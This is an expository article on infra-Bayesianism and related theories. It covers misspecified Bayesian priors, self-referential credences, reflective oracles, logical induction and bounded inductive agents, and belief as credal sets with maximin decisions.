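# Infra-Bayesian imprecise beliefs and the alternative of precise credences about oneself

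## The Bayesian agent and the assumption that its hypotheses contain the truth

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of belief, learning and decision for agents that cannot describe their world exactly. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced it in 2020 in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. An ordinary Bayesian agent has precise credences, meaning that its degree of belief in any claim is a single number between 0 and 1. An infra-Bayesian agent may instead have an imprecise credence, which is a range or set of numbers, and it rates each course of action by the worst expected result across its set of probability distributions. Philosophers have also arrived at imprecise credences by considering claims about a believer's own credences for which no single number is stable. Infra-Bayesianism starts from a different problem, which is that the standard theorems about Bayesian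 agents assume that the agent's hypotheses contain the truth, and an agent in the real world can hardly expect to satisfy that assumption.

### Environments, policies and priors

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn by acting. At each time step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation. A history is a finite sequence of action-observation pairs. An environment is a function that takes a history and the agent's next action and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. A policy gives the agent's action for every sequence of observations it might receive. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history, and a loss function scores each history from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). In *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), the mathematician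 Brittany Gelb gives the example of a bird with three levers, each of which releases seeds with its own fixed probability. The bird's loss is 0 when seeds come out and 1 when they do not.

The agent does not know which environment it is in. It starts with a class of candidate environments, called hypotheses, and a probability distribution over them, called the prior. To update, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the actual observations under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The result is the posterior. A weighted average of environments, called a mixture, is itself an environment, so the agent can plan as if it were in the mixture. A policy with the lowest expected loss in the mixture is Bayes-optimal.

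A learning problem is realizable if the true environment is among the hypotheses and has a prior weight above zero, however small. Otherwise, the problem is non-realizable and the prior is misspecified.

Even a small prior weight on the true environment limits how badly the agent can predict over time. If that weight is w, the mixture gives every sequence of observations at least w times its true probability. Suppose the agent's score is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. Then its total score can never fall more than ln(1/w) below the score of the true probabilities, however long it runs. For a weight of one in a thousand, that limit is about 6.9 over all of time, so the agent's predictions must eventually be almost as good as the true probabilities. The merging-of-opinions theorem of Blackwell and Dubins gives a stronger result, that in the realizable case the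 agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities. This holds only for the policy the agent actually follows, and the agent may stay wrong forever about what would have happened under a different one.

Guarantees about loss need more than guarantees about prediction. In the classical theory, an agent's regret is its expected loss minus the loss of the best policy for the true environment. A family of policies learns a class of environments if its regret in every member falls to zero as the agent gives more and more weight to the distant future. Gelb states the central result that if some family of policies learns a countable class, Bayes-optimal policies learn it too, provided that the prior gives every member a positive weight. If one environment has weight zero, the agent's performance there does not affect the average loss it minimises, so a Bayes-optimal policy can do arbitrarily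 badly there.

Realizability alone does not guarantee low regret either. Gelb uses a standard example with two environments. In the first, going left at the start leads to heaven forever and going right leads to hell forever, and the second swaps the directions. An agent with both environments in its prior has the truth among its hypotheses, but it must still guess its first move, and it cannot undo a wrong guess whatever it learns afterwards.

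### A fair coin and two false hypotheses

Realizability fails in the following example, which is small enough to work out by hand. An agent watches a coin being tossed and has two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.3 and that it is 0.7. It gives each a prior weight of one half, but the coin is fair.

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same factor, so only the surplus of heads over tails matters. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, the surplus has a standard deviation of 10. A surplus of 10 heads (55 heads, 45 tails) is not unusual, and it gives odds of (7/3)^10, or nearly 4,800 to 1. The agent then has a credence of 0.9998 in a false hypothesis. It would be just as sure of the other hypothesis after 45 heads and 55 tails. Both credences stay below 99% only if the number of heads is between 48 and 52, which happens in about 38%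 of runs.

The data contain no evidence for either hypothesis over the other, and considerable evidence against both. A fair coin is about 88 times as likely to produce a sequence with 55 heads as a coin of bias 0.7. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another, so this evidence does not affect the posterior. More tosses make the problem worse, because the log-odds follow a random walk whose typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of tosses. Such a walk always returns to zero, so the agent will swing repeatedly between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

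When its credence in the 0.7 hypothesis is close to 1, the agent will pay almost 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads and is worth 50 cents. Its shortfall in logarithmic score against the truth also grows by about 0.09 per toss without limit, whereas realizability would have capped it. Giving the fair coin a prior weight of 1% would fix both problems, because after 1,000 tosses that hypothesis would almost certainly hold nearly all the posterior probability.

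Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, analyse the same set-up with biases of 0.4 and 0.6 and call it the fair-coin paradox. After 1,000 tosses the posterior lies between 1% and 99% in only 27% of data sets, and after a million tosses in fewer than 1%. They wanted to explain why Bayesian methods so often give near-certain support to particular evolutionary trees. The first such calculation, for five species of great apes, gave its tree a probability of 0.9999 from 739 sites in the genetic sequence. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) mentions similar random-walk behaviour as a general large-sample result for equally misspecified models.

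The agent can become nearly certain of the worse of two wrong hypotheses even without an exact tie. Yang and Zhu also compare 0.42 with 0.6, where 0.42 is closer to the truth and must win eventually. After 1,000 tosses, 0.6 still has more than 99% of the posterior in 14.8% of data sets. In some problems, the posterior does not favour the best available approximation even in the long run. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted regression models that assume equal noise everywhere to data in which about half the points had no noise. The simplest model was the best available approximation and had substantial prior weight, but as the sample grew, the posterior moved to more and more complex models that predicted badly. Grünwald and van Ommen obtained much better results by raising the likelihood to a power below 1, which slows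 the updating, and by learning that power from the data. Their remedy is for prediction from independent samples, which is easier than the problem faced by an agent whose actions affect what it sees next.

Some misspecification does little harm. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) describes an agent that assumes a coin has a fixed unknown bias and initially treats all biases as equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, it predicts heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the prediction settles at 1/2. The agent misses the pattern but finds the best approximation among its hypotheses. If the coin instead gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the prediction keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. At the end of each long run, the agent favours another toss like those in that run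 by roughly two to one, but the next run consists entirely of the opposite outcome.

Without realizability, the agent loses the guarantee, and its performance depends on facts about the world that its posterior may not reveal. Some guarantees survive for ergodic environments, which, roughly, settle into a stable statistical pattern. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Kosoy called ergodicity a very strong assumption that realistic cases do not meet. She observed that physical systems settle down when they reach thermodynamic equilibrium, but that for the universe as a whole this would be its heat death.

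### Why an agent inside its world cannot expect realizability

Adding the missing hypothesis solved the problem for the coin, but an agent that has to learn about the whole world cannot do this. Kosoy explains why in terms of computation. To update and plan, the agent must work out what its many hypotheses predict, so each one must take less computation than the agent as a whole. But the world contains the agent, so an exact description of the world has to reproduce the agent's own computation along with everything else. No hypothesis within the agent's computational limits can do that. In Kosoy's words, the agent is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". Gelb calls this limitation irreflexivity.

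A more elaborate prior does not help. A probability distribution over distributions averages to a single distribution, which also has limited complexity if the agent can compute it. Kosoy concludes that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". They assign probability 1 to this false claim, so no observation can lower their credence in it.

Appel and Kosoy, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), point out that the world can also contain agents more complex than this one, and that some of them may model it. Gelb gives an example. A predictor called Omega has two yes-no questions, each with an even chance of either answer, and will put one of them to Bob, a Bayesian. Bob can decline to bet, or he can bet and win $1.10 for a right answer or lose $1 for a wrong one. He assumes that his answer has no influence on the truth, puts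 his chance of being right at one half and expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega can foresee both the truth and Bob's replies, and it asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob therefore wins only when he would be right on both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round. To predict this, he would need an accurate model of Omega, which already contains an accurate model of him.

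A reader of Gelb's post objected that learning need not involve running the hypotheses. Suppose an unknown function gives either the size of the largest clique in a graph (a set of points all joined to one another) or the size of the largest independent set (a set of points with no joins among them). No known efficient method computes either, but a learner can identify the function with one query, because in a graph of n points with every pair joined, the first answer is n and the second is 1. The reply under the post accepted the example but called it mostly immaterial, since it remains very implausible that people can write down a class of hypotheses that an agent can feasibly learn and that contains an exact description of the universe. The objection does show that a function can be too hard to compute and still be possible to identify. This is less helpful to an agent that has to act,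 because a learner that has identified the clique function still cannot predict its value on the next large graph.

Appel and Kosoy conclude that an agent that cannot learn the true environment may still learn and exploit some of the environment's properties, such as the fact that every other bit in a stream is 0. A hypothesis of this kind leaves the remaining bits open, and the 2020 posts represent it by a set of distributions. The theory borrows from imprecise probability, an older field that already used such sets. By Appel's account, Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel wrote them up and filled out the proofs.

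The first presentation was hard to follow because it went almost at once to very general objects (scaled distributions with an added constant and, in intermediate steps, negative weights). A later note on the opening post calls its notation obsolete and refers newcomers to Gelb's five-part *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which began to appear in May 2025. Gelb starts from classical reinforcement learning, replaces single distributions with credal sets (closed convex sets of distributions) and leaves the more general objects to the end. The treatment of predictors also changed. In the 2020 posts, the agent would receive an enormous reward if it ever contradicted a prediction of its own behaviour. In *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, the last part of the sequence, Gelb instead removes probability from such a case and interprets the missing amount as the probability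 of a logical contradiction.

### A world too large, and a belief that changes its object

When Filan asked why an agent cannot have a perfect model of itself, Kosoy gave two reasons. The first is that such a model would require too much computation. The second is that nobody can tell you what you will do, because you might listen to the prediction and then do the opposite. She treats both as cases of non-realizability, but either can occur without the other.

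The weather is an example of the first. It is far too complex for any agent to describe exactly, but it does not depend on what a forecaster believes. A correct description exists, and a larger computer would bring the agent's best hypothesis closer to it.

The second can arise even in a tiny world. Suppose an agent can go left or right, hears a forecast of its choice, and always takes the other action. Its behaviour is trivial to compute, and an observer who doesn't tell the agent their prediction can predict it perfectly. But no definite forecast that the agent hears can be right, however much computing power the forecaster has. The same problem arises without any action when a sentence refers to the credence someone has in it.

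Many cases of practical interest lie between these two. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the example of human drivers who learn to anticipate the driving style of an autonomous car. The drivers are too complex for the car to model exactly, and they respond to its policy as well as its individual manoeuvres. A model of traffic that the car learned under one policy can therefore stop being accurate once the car adopts another.

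## Why an agent may have no consistent single credence about itself

Logic has a counterpart to the forecast that its hearer can defy, and it doesn't require anyone to act. In the doctoral thesis *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) examines the sentence π: "The probability of π is not at least 1/2." If "probability" means an agent's credence, π is true exactly when the agent's credence in it is below 1/2.

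Her everyday version, adapted from an example by Hilary Greaves, concerns Alice, who is up for promotion. Alice's boss is insecure and will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. Alice can't fake a lack of confidence, so she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2.

Suppose Alice understands the arrangement and has a credence of 0.3 that she will get the promotion. Since 0.3 is below 1/2, she can work out that she will get it, so her credence should be 1. But if her credence is 1, she will not get it, so it should be 0, and if it is 0, she will get it.

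A claim about one's own credence does not always rule out a consistent credence. In another of Campbell-Moore's examples, a reliable yoga teacher tells you that you will manage a handstand if and only if your credence that you will manage it is at least 1/2. Two credences are then consistent, 0 and 1, whereas Alice has none.

One response is that Alice should not believe in the arrangement. Egan and Elga argued in 2005 that a rational agent never takes herself to be an anti-expert, someone whose considered opinions on a subject tend to be false. Campbell-Moore replies that this response cannot work for π. Logicians can give every sentence a code number. In a language that contains arithmetic and a probability predicate for those numbers, a standard result called the diagonal lemma yields a sentence provably equivalent to the claim that its own probability is not at least 1/2. An agent who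 trusts arithmetic has to accept that equivalence.

A more restrictive language would exclude π, but it would also exclude useful general claims, such as "Artemisa is certain that Chris has some credences strictly between 0 and 1". Self-reference can also arise by accident. Campbell-Moore imagines a candidate named Smith who doesn't know he will be the next Prime Minister and says he doesn't have high credence in anything the next Prime Minister says today.

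### The contradiction, premise by premise

The argument about Alice relied on several assumptions. Campbell-Moore's formal version uses four:

1. Equivalence: if arithmetic proves two sentences equivalent, the agent has the same credence in both.
2. Negation: if the agent's credence in a sentence is 1, her credence in its negation is 0.
3. Positive introspection: if her credence in a sentence is at least 1/2, she has credence 1 that it is at least 1/2.
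4. Negative introspection: if her credence in a sentence is not at least 1/2, she has credence 1 that it is not.

If an agent is certain of arithmetic, equivalence and negation follow from the probability axioms. Let H be the sentence "my credence in π is at least 1/2". Then π is equivalent to not-H.

Suppose first that her credence in π is at least 1/2. By positive introspection, her credence in H is 1. By negation, her credence in not-H is 0, and by equivalence her credence in π is also 0, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose that her credence in π is below 1/2. By negative introspection, her credence in not-H is 1, and by equivalence her credence in π is 1, again a contradiction.

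More computing power does not help her, just as it does not help with the forecast that its hearer defies. She has to give up either one of the premises or the assumption that her credence is a single number.

### Caie's case for incoherent credences

Michael Caie concluded in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) that rationality may require incoherent credences, meaning credences that violate the probability axioms. According to Campbell-Moore, he gave two arguments. The first is that, because of the contradiction, an agent who keeps introspection must drop one of the axioms. The second concerns accuracy.

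Accuracy arguments usually support the axioms. They use a measure of how far an agent's credences are from the truth, where a truth counts as 1 and a falsehood as 0. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared distance. For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth however the world turns out. Caie objected that when a sentence is about the agent's own credences, her choice of credences helps determine how the world turns out. He proposed that she judge each possible set of credences only by its accuracy in the world that would exist if she adopted it.

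π is true exactly when the agent's credence in it is below 1/2, so a credence of 1/2 makes π false. If she also has credence 1 in not-π, her Brier score is (0.25 + 0)/2, or 0.125. Any credence below 1/2 in π would make π true and put her more than 1/2 away from the truth about it, so no other pair has a Brier score this low. But 1/2 and 1 add up to 1.5, and the probability axioms require credences in a sentence and its negation to add up to 1. The best coherent choice is 1/2 in each, which scores 0.25.

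Campbell-Moore accepts the calculation but rejects Caie's rule. Her first objection uses a sentence that is true exactly when the agent's credence in it is at most 1/2. The rule selects a credence of 1/2 in this sentence and 0 in its negation. The sentence is then a truth about the agent's own credence, yet the agent gives it a credence of only 1/2. So the rule violates introspection, although in his other argument Caie gave up the axioms in order to keep introspection.

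The rule can also require a credence of 1/2 in π and 0 in "π and π", which any competent reasoner would recognise as the same claim. If credences may lie outside the range from 0 to 1, the most accurate credence is −1/4 for a sentence that is true exactly when the agent's credence in it is between −1/4 and 1/2. Caie could exclude negative credences by stipulation, but then accuracy would no longer explain why credences lie between 0 and 1.

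The credences selected also depend on the accuracy measure. Campbell-Moore constructs a sentence for which the Brier score selects a credence of 0.6 in the sentence and 0.2 in its negation, while absolute distance selects 0.5 and 0. Absolute distance matches a rule for limiting guaranteed betting losses, so an agent who bet on her credences and followed Caie's rule with the Brier score could fail to minimise those losses.

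These objections count heavily against the rule, but they do not provide a coherent alternative for π. Campbell-Moore follows Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein, who hold that credences should fit the world and that an agent gets no credit for changing the world to fit her credences. On Campbell-Moore's proposal, an introspective agent assesses other credences by the world as it is under her current ones. If her credence in π is 1/3, π is true and the most accurate credence is 1. Once she adopts credence 1, π is false and the most accurate credence is 0. Whatever credence she has in π, a different one looks more accurate to her.

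Bowen (2021) argues in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* for suspending judgment about π. Campbell-Moore has developed a semantics in which some sentences get a range of values. Other proposals keep single numbers but give up something else.

### Revision sequences and open intervals

The revision theory of probability, which Hannes Leitgeb began in 2012 and Campbell-Moore extended, incorporates this instability. It starts with some assignment of probabilities. Each step determines which sentences are true under the current assignment and uses the result to define the next one. For an introspective agent, the credence in π alternates between 1 and 0. After infinitely many steps, a limit stage sums up the earlier ones, and the sequence continues from there.

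In one version, the probability of a sentence is the share of earlier stages at which it was true. If the starting credence is 0, π is true, so the share is 1. At 1, π is false and the share falls to 1/2; at 1/2, π is false again and the share falls to 1/3. The values then run 2/4, 2/5, 3/6, 3/7 and so on towards 1/2, but a credence of exactly 1/2 still makes π false. The theory keeps classical logic and the probability axioms at every stage. Its drawback, according to Campbell-Moore, is that no stage can be singled out as correct. An agent who needs a number to act on has no reason to stop at one stage rather than the next.

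Paul Christiano and co-authors instead weakened introspection. They wanted a probabilistic truth predicate to substitute for the ordinary one, which a consistent classical language cannot define for itself. Campbell-Moore (2015) reports in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* that they proved the axioms are consistent with introspection for open intervals. If the agent's credence lies strictly between two values, she is certain that it does, but she need not be certain whether it equals a particular value.

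This fixes the credence in π at exactly 1/2. If it were below 1/2, it would lie in an open interval below 1/2, so the agent would be certain that it was below 1/2, and her credence in π would be 1. If it were above 1/2, she would be certain of that, and her credence in π would be 0. At 1/2 neither argument applies. The agent is certain that her credence lies in any open interval around 1/2, however narrow, such as 0.499 to 0.501, but her credence that it is at least 1/2 is only 1/2. She can know her credence to any precision short of exactness, so the loss seems small.

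Campbell-Moore describes another problem, which also arises at the last stage of Leitgeb's construction. For some property of numbers, the agent is certain that at least one of 0, 1, 2 and so on has it, but for every n she is also certain that none of the numbers up to n has it. Her credence that some number has the property is therefore 1, while her credence that some number up to n has it stays at 0 as n grows.

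Computation is a more serious obstacle for a real agent. Credences that obey the axioms over arithmetic must be 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that arithmetic refutes. No algorithm can calculate such credences even roughly, because it could then separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which logicians have shown no algorithm can do. The two theories also do not cover learning. They assign values to sentences and contain no hypotheses about other agents, so they leave open whether an agent among its equals can have the truth among its hypotheses.

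### Reflective oracles and the grain of truth

Game theorists know that question as the grain-of-truth problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. Several Bayesian players play an endless game, and each has a prior over the others' policies. For a player's problem to be realizable, its prior must give positive weight, a grain of truth, to what the others actually do. But the others choose the policies that are best according to their own priors. So the class of policies that the players consider possible must contain the policies that are best for someone with a prior over that class.

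Some small classes have this property. One example comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any single round by defecting, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Consider the policies that cooperate until some date, or forever, and switch permanently to defection at that date or as soon as either player defects. Whatever prior a player has over these policies, one of them is optimal under that prior. This example covers only one game, which the players know in advance, and several theorems show that going beyond such cases is hard. The class of all policies doesn't help because it is too large for any useful prior. The players also can't simply run each other's programs, because the first would simulate the second simulating the first, without end.

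Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) present what they call a formal and general solution in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. It uses a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015. Players' policies are programs that can use random bits and can query the oracle about whether a given program, on a given input, produces a given output with probability above a number p. The oracle returns "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below, and it may answer at random if the two are equal. The program in the query may itself use the oracle.

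Wyeth and colleagues describe a program built like π, with two possible outputs, A and B. It asks the oracle whether its own probability of producing A is above 1/2, then produces B after a "yes" and A after a "no". An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong, because the program would never produce A after a "yes" and would always produce A after a "no". The oracle is consistent only if it answers "yes" half the time. The program then produces A with probability exactly 1/2, where the oracle is free to randomise. Repeated queries can locate a probability as closely as anyone likes, but they cannot establish that it equals the threshold. Christiano and co-authors made much the same concession with open intervals.

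With the oracle, the class of policies becomes closed in the required way. It contains every computable policy and the Bayes-optimal policies for every reasonable prior over the class. If the players know the game and it repeats the same stage each round, Bayesian players converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than a small amount by switching policy. If they do not know the game, the result holds for players that use Thompson sampling, drawing one hypothesis at random from the posterior and acting as if it were true. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein announced a solution in 2016. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom worked on the earlier paper, judge that it did not fully state or prove an answer to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, because its convergence result was for Thompson sampling rather than Bayes-optimal play.

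This restores realizability for an agent among equals. Kosoy's argument from computation no longer applies, because the oracle gives the agent and its hypotheses the same computing power. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, has every computable environment as a hypothesis. It is not computable, so it is not among its own hypotheses, but *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that a version with a reflective oracle faces a realizable problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the approach to agents whose hypotheses are whole universes that may contain Bayesian agents of the same kind, and proves that a suitable oracle exists.

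The drawback is that nobody can build the oracle. The best available result is that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce approximations that converge to the oracle's values, but nobody can calculate in advance how long to run it for a given accuracy. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* treats limit-computability as an advantage because it gives the agent an algorithm it can stop at any time to get a current best guess. Most constructions this general don't offer that, but when the algorithm stops, the agent cannot tell how far its guess is from the truth.

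The players must also share one oracle. When several consistent sets of beliefs are possible, the oracle selects one for all the players, and the theory does not explain how separately built agents would agree on it.

Realizability also leaves open how an agent should respond to a predictor. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one that certainly contains some money. A predictor has filled the closed box only if it foresaw that the agent would leave the second. A predictor that used the oracle to forecast the agent would be among the agent's hypotheses. But each player in this framework compares its actions while holding its environment fixed. Whatever the forecast was, the second box adds to the reward, so the agent takes both. It accurately predicts that the closed box will be empty, but it still doesn't leave the second box, which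 would have led the predictor to fill the closed one.

### Prices, promises and bounded agents

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, does not use an oracle. It treats credences as prices in a market for sentences, where a share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if false. The traders are all the programs that run within a certain time limit, and an algorithm sets the prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

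A sentence like π must now refer to a particular day, as in "today's price of this sentence is below 1/2". If today's price is 0.4, the sentence is true, and anyone who buys it gains 0.6. If the price is 0.6, the sentence is false, and anyone who sells it gains 0.6. A trader could exploit either mistake if it kept recurring. But the rules require the size of a trade to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at 0.4 and sells at 0.6 must therefore trade nothing at some price in between, and the algorithm can choose that price. As days pass, the prices of such sentences converge to 1/2.

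The prices are computable, and they need to satisfy the probability axioms only in the limit, not on any given day. The theory doesn't require realizability either, because it guarantees that no trader in the class can exploit the market, and no trader has to be right about the world. However, the theory is about belief and does not easily extend to choice. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, report that an agent cannot simply maximise expected reward with these prices, because it would need reliable estimates for actions it never takes. Choosing at random some of the time would solve this, but they do not think rationality should require it.

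Their own theory starts with an agent that makes an endless series of choices and sees only the reward of the option it takes. In one of their test cases, the first option always pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent could work out every logical fact, including its own choice. If it were going to take the first option, it would know that the second was worth 1 and switch. If it were going to take the second, it would know that option was worth 0 and switch back. So no deterministic agent that knows every logical fact can satisfy standard decision theory here.

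Oesterheld and colleagues replace the demand for correct beliefs with two conditions on long-run behaviour. In each round the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. The first condition is that its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the limit. The second concerns hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option with a promised reward. If a hypothesis's promised reward exceeds the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must test the hypothesis repeatedly by following its recommendations, and the total reward from those tests must fall further and further below the total promised. Roughly, the agent may ignore a high promised reward only if it has good evidence that such promises fail. An agent that meets both conditions is called a boundedly rational inductive agent.

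In the test case, one hypothesis recommends the first option and promises 1/2. Its promise always holds exactly, so its record never gets worse, and the agent can estimate less than 1/2 only finitely many times. The agent cannot overestimate on average, so it must earn 1/2 per round in the long run. The second option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the agent comes to choose the first almost always, without needing to know what the second would have paid.

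The same reasoning leads these agents to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is reliable, the agent gets the large prize every time it follows a hypothesis that recommends one box and promises that prize. Any hypothesis that promises as much for taking both boxes fails its tests. The agent learns this policy from the results of its choices and needs no theory of the predictor.

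Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to a limit set by its past record, and the highest bidder determines the agent's choice. If every hypothesis runs within a certain time limit, the agent needs more time only by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. But they also prove that, apart from trivial cases, the agent cannot run within the limit itself, so it falls just outside its own class of hypotheses, as Kosoy's argument would suggest. This is less of a problem than it would be for a Bayesian, because the agent's guarantees do not require any hypothesis to be true.

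The guarantees hold only in the limit, and they don't fully determine how two such agents will play against each other. Each will eventually average at least its maximin reward, the most it can secure with a fixed action whatever the other does. Almost any pattern of play that gives both agents more than this is possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, they may learn to cooperate or settle into play barely better than mutual defection, and both outcomes satisfy the criterion.

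## Beliefs as convex sets of distributions, and how they are updated

Boundedly rational inductive agents don't need true hypotheses because they test what each hypothesis promises. Infra-Bayesianism still uses true hypotheses but allows them to be incomplete. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it is true if the set contains the actual distribution.

### Credal sets and maximin

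A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that if two distributions are in the set, so is every weighted average of them, and "closed" means that the set includes its boundary. Suppose an urn contains 100 balls, each red or black, and the agent knows only that at most 25 are red. Its credal set contains every distribution that gives red a probability between 0 and 1/4.

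The agent has no probabilities for the values within that range. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. It differs from spreading credence evenly, since an agent that considered every number of red balls from 0 to 25 equally likely would have a precise credence of 1/8 in red.

The lower expectation of a policy is the smallest expected reward that any distribution in the set gives it. Maximin means choosing the policy with the highest lower expectation. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates this rule with the Ellsberg paradox, an experiment with two urns. Urn I contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn II contains 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown proportion. People usually value a $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on black equally if both are on the same urn, but they value both bets less for urn II.

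No precise credences can explain this. If q is someone's credence in red, the bet on red is worth 100q dollars and the bet on black is worth 100(1 − q), so the values of the two bets on either urn must add up to $100. Suppose instead that q ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 for urn II. The bet on red then has a lower expectation of $30, at q = 0.3, and so does the bet on black, at q = 0.7. For urn I, q is exactly 1/2, so each bet is worth $50.

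The experiment is evidence about how people choose, but they may be choosing badly. The infra-Bayesian argument for maximin is that if the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected reward is guaranteed to be at least the lower expectation of its policy. An agent that judged policies by their best case would have no such guarantee.

An agent with a credal set can sometimes gain by randomising, which never helps a Bayesian. Suppose the agent may bet on one colour from urn II for free. Betting on either colour guarantees an expected payoff of only $30, but choosing the colour with a fair coin guarantees $50, because 50q + 50(1 − q) = 50 whatever q is. This assumes that the contents of the urn do not depend on the coin. Infra-Bayesian theory usually avoids the assumption by treating policies as deterministic and any random device as part of the environment, where it may be biased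 or readable by other agents.

Maximin is mathematically the same as a game against an opponent who wants the agent to do badly. Kosoy points out that this opponent only represents caution about the Knightian part of the uncertainty.

Some infra-Bayesian texts use rewards and others use losses. If the worst possible reward is w and the best is b, a reward r becomes a loss of (b − r)/(b − w). When rewards run from 0 to 1, this is 1 − r. The highest expected loss is then 1 minus the lower expectation of the reward, so the maximin policy for rewards also minimizes the highest expected loss.

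### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

One hypothesis about an infinite sequence of bits is that every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits can be anything. Infra-Bayesianism represents this hypothesis as the set of all distributions over infinite sequences that give the rule probability 1. The set is convex because any weighted average of two such distributions also gives the rule probability 1.

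A ticket that pays 1 if bit 4 equals bit 3 has a lower expectation of 1. A ticket that pays 1 if bit 3 is a 1 has a lower expectation of 0, because the set includes distributions on which bit 3 is always 0. The opposite ticket, which pays 1 if bit 3 is a 0, also has a lower expectation of 0. So the agent will pay up to the full value for a bet on an even bit once it has seen the preceding bit, but nothing for a bet on an odd bit. It would still pay 1 for both tickets on bit 3 together, since one of them must win.

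A Bayesian agent can fail to learn this rule even if its hypotheses include every computable one. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) describes a sequence built to make such a predictor fail. The construction uses the predictor's own probabilities to choose the odd bits, and each even bit copies the bit before it. At infinitely many even positions, the predictor gives the correct bit a probability that is below 1 by at least some fixed margin. The whole sequence is not computable, so it is not among the predictor's hypotheses, even though half of its bits follow a trivial rule.

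Kosoy had already constructed a forecaster that can learn such rules in *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017). The forecaster starts with a countable list of incomplete hypotheses that meet certain technical conditions. With probability 1, its predictions converge to every hypothesis on the list that is true.

Besides leaving out some time steps, an incomplete hypothesis can specify an observation only partly. If observations are numbers from 0 to 3, a hypothesis might specify only that the next one is odd. In another of the paper's examples, there are three possible observations, and the hypothesis is that each always has a probability of at least 0.1. This covers any process that the agent watches through a sensor with a 30% chance of producing a uniformly random reading.

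For an agent that acts, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a law, which maps each policy to a credal set of distributions over histories. Kosoy gives the simplified example of an algorithm that sets a city's traffic lights. The residents of one neighbourhood make a fixed expected number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and the light settings. The hypothesis specifies the expected total but not the split.

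A law contains less information than a list of possible environments, because lists that differ only in ways that can never matter give the same law. Suppose one environment always produces outcome 0 and another always produces outcome 1. A third produces outcome 0 if the agent takes action 0 and outcome 1 if it takes action 1. Whatever the agent does, the third environment behaves like one of the other two, so adding it to the list does not change the law.

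### Mixtures, unions and convexity

An agent with several hypotheses can combine them either by giving them prior weights and forming a mixture, or by treating the choice between them as Knightian uncertainty and forming a union. For example, one hypothesis might put the probability of heads between 0.2 and 0.4, and another between 0.6 and 0.8.

To form a mixture with equal weights, the agent averages one distribution from each set, in every possible combination, which gives probabilities of heads from 0.4 to 0.6. A ticket that pays 1 on heads has a lower expectation of 0.4, the average of 0.2 and 0.6. A union has no weights. The agent combines the two sets and adds the missing averages, which gives probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8. The ticket's lower expectation is 0.2, the smaller of the two. In general, a mixture averages the lower expectations of its hypotheses, and a union takes the lowest.

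Filling in the averages doesn't change any choice under maximin, although it seems to add beliefs that the agent doesn't have. For example, the completed union allows a probability of 0.5, which neither hypothesis does. The expected reward under an average of two distributions is the same average of their two expected rewards, so it can't be lower than both. Adding averages therefore never lowers the minimum. Adding the boundary doesn't either, because the values there are limits of values inside. If the set has finitely many corners, the agent only needs to check those.

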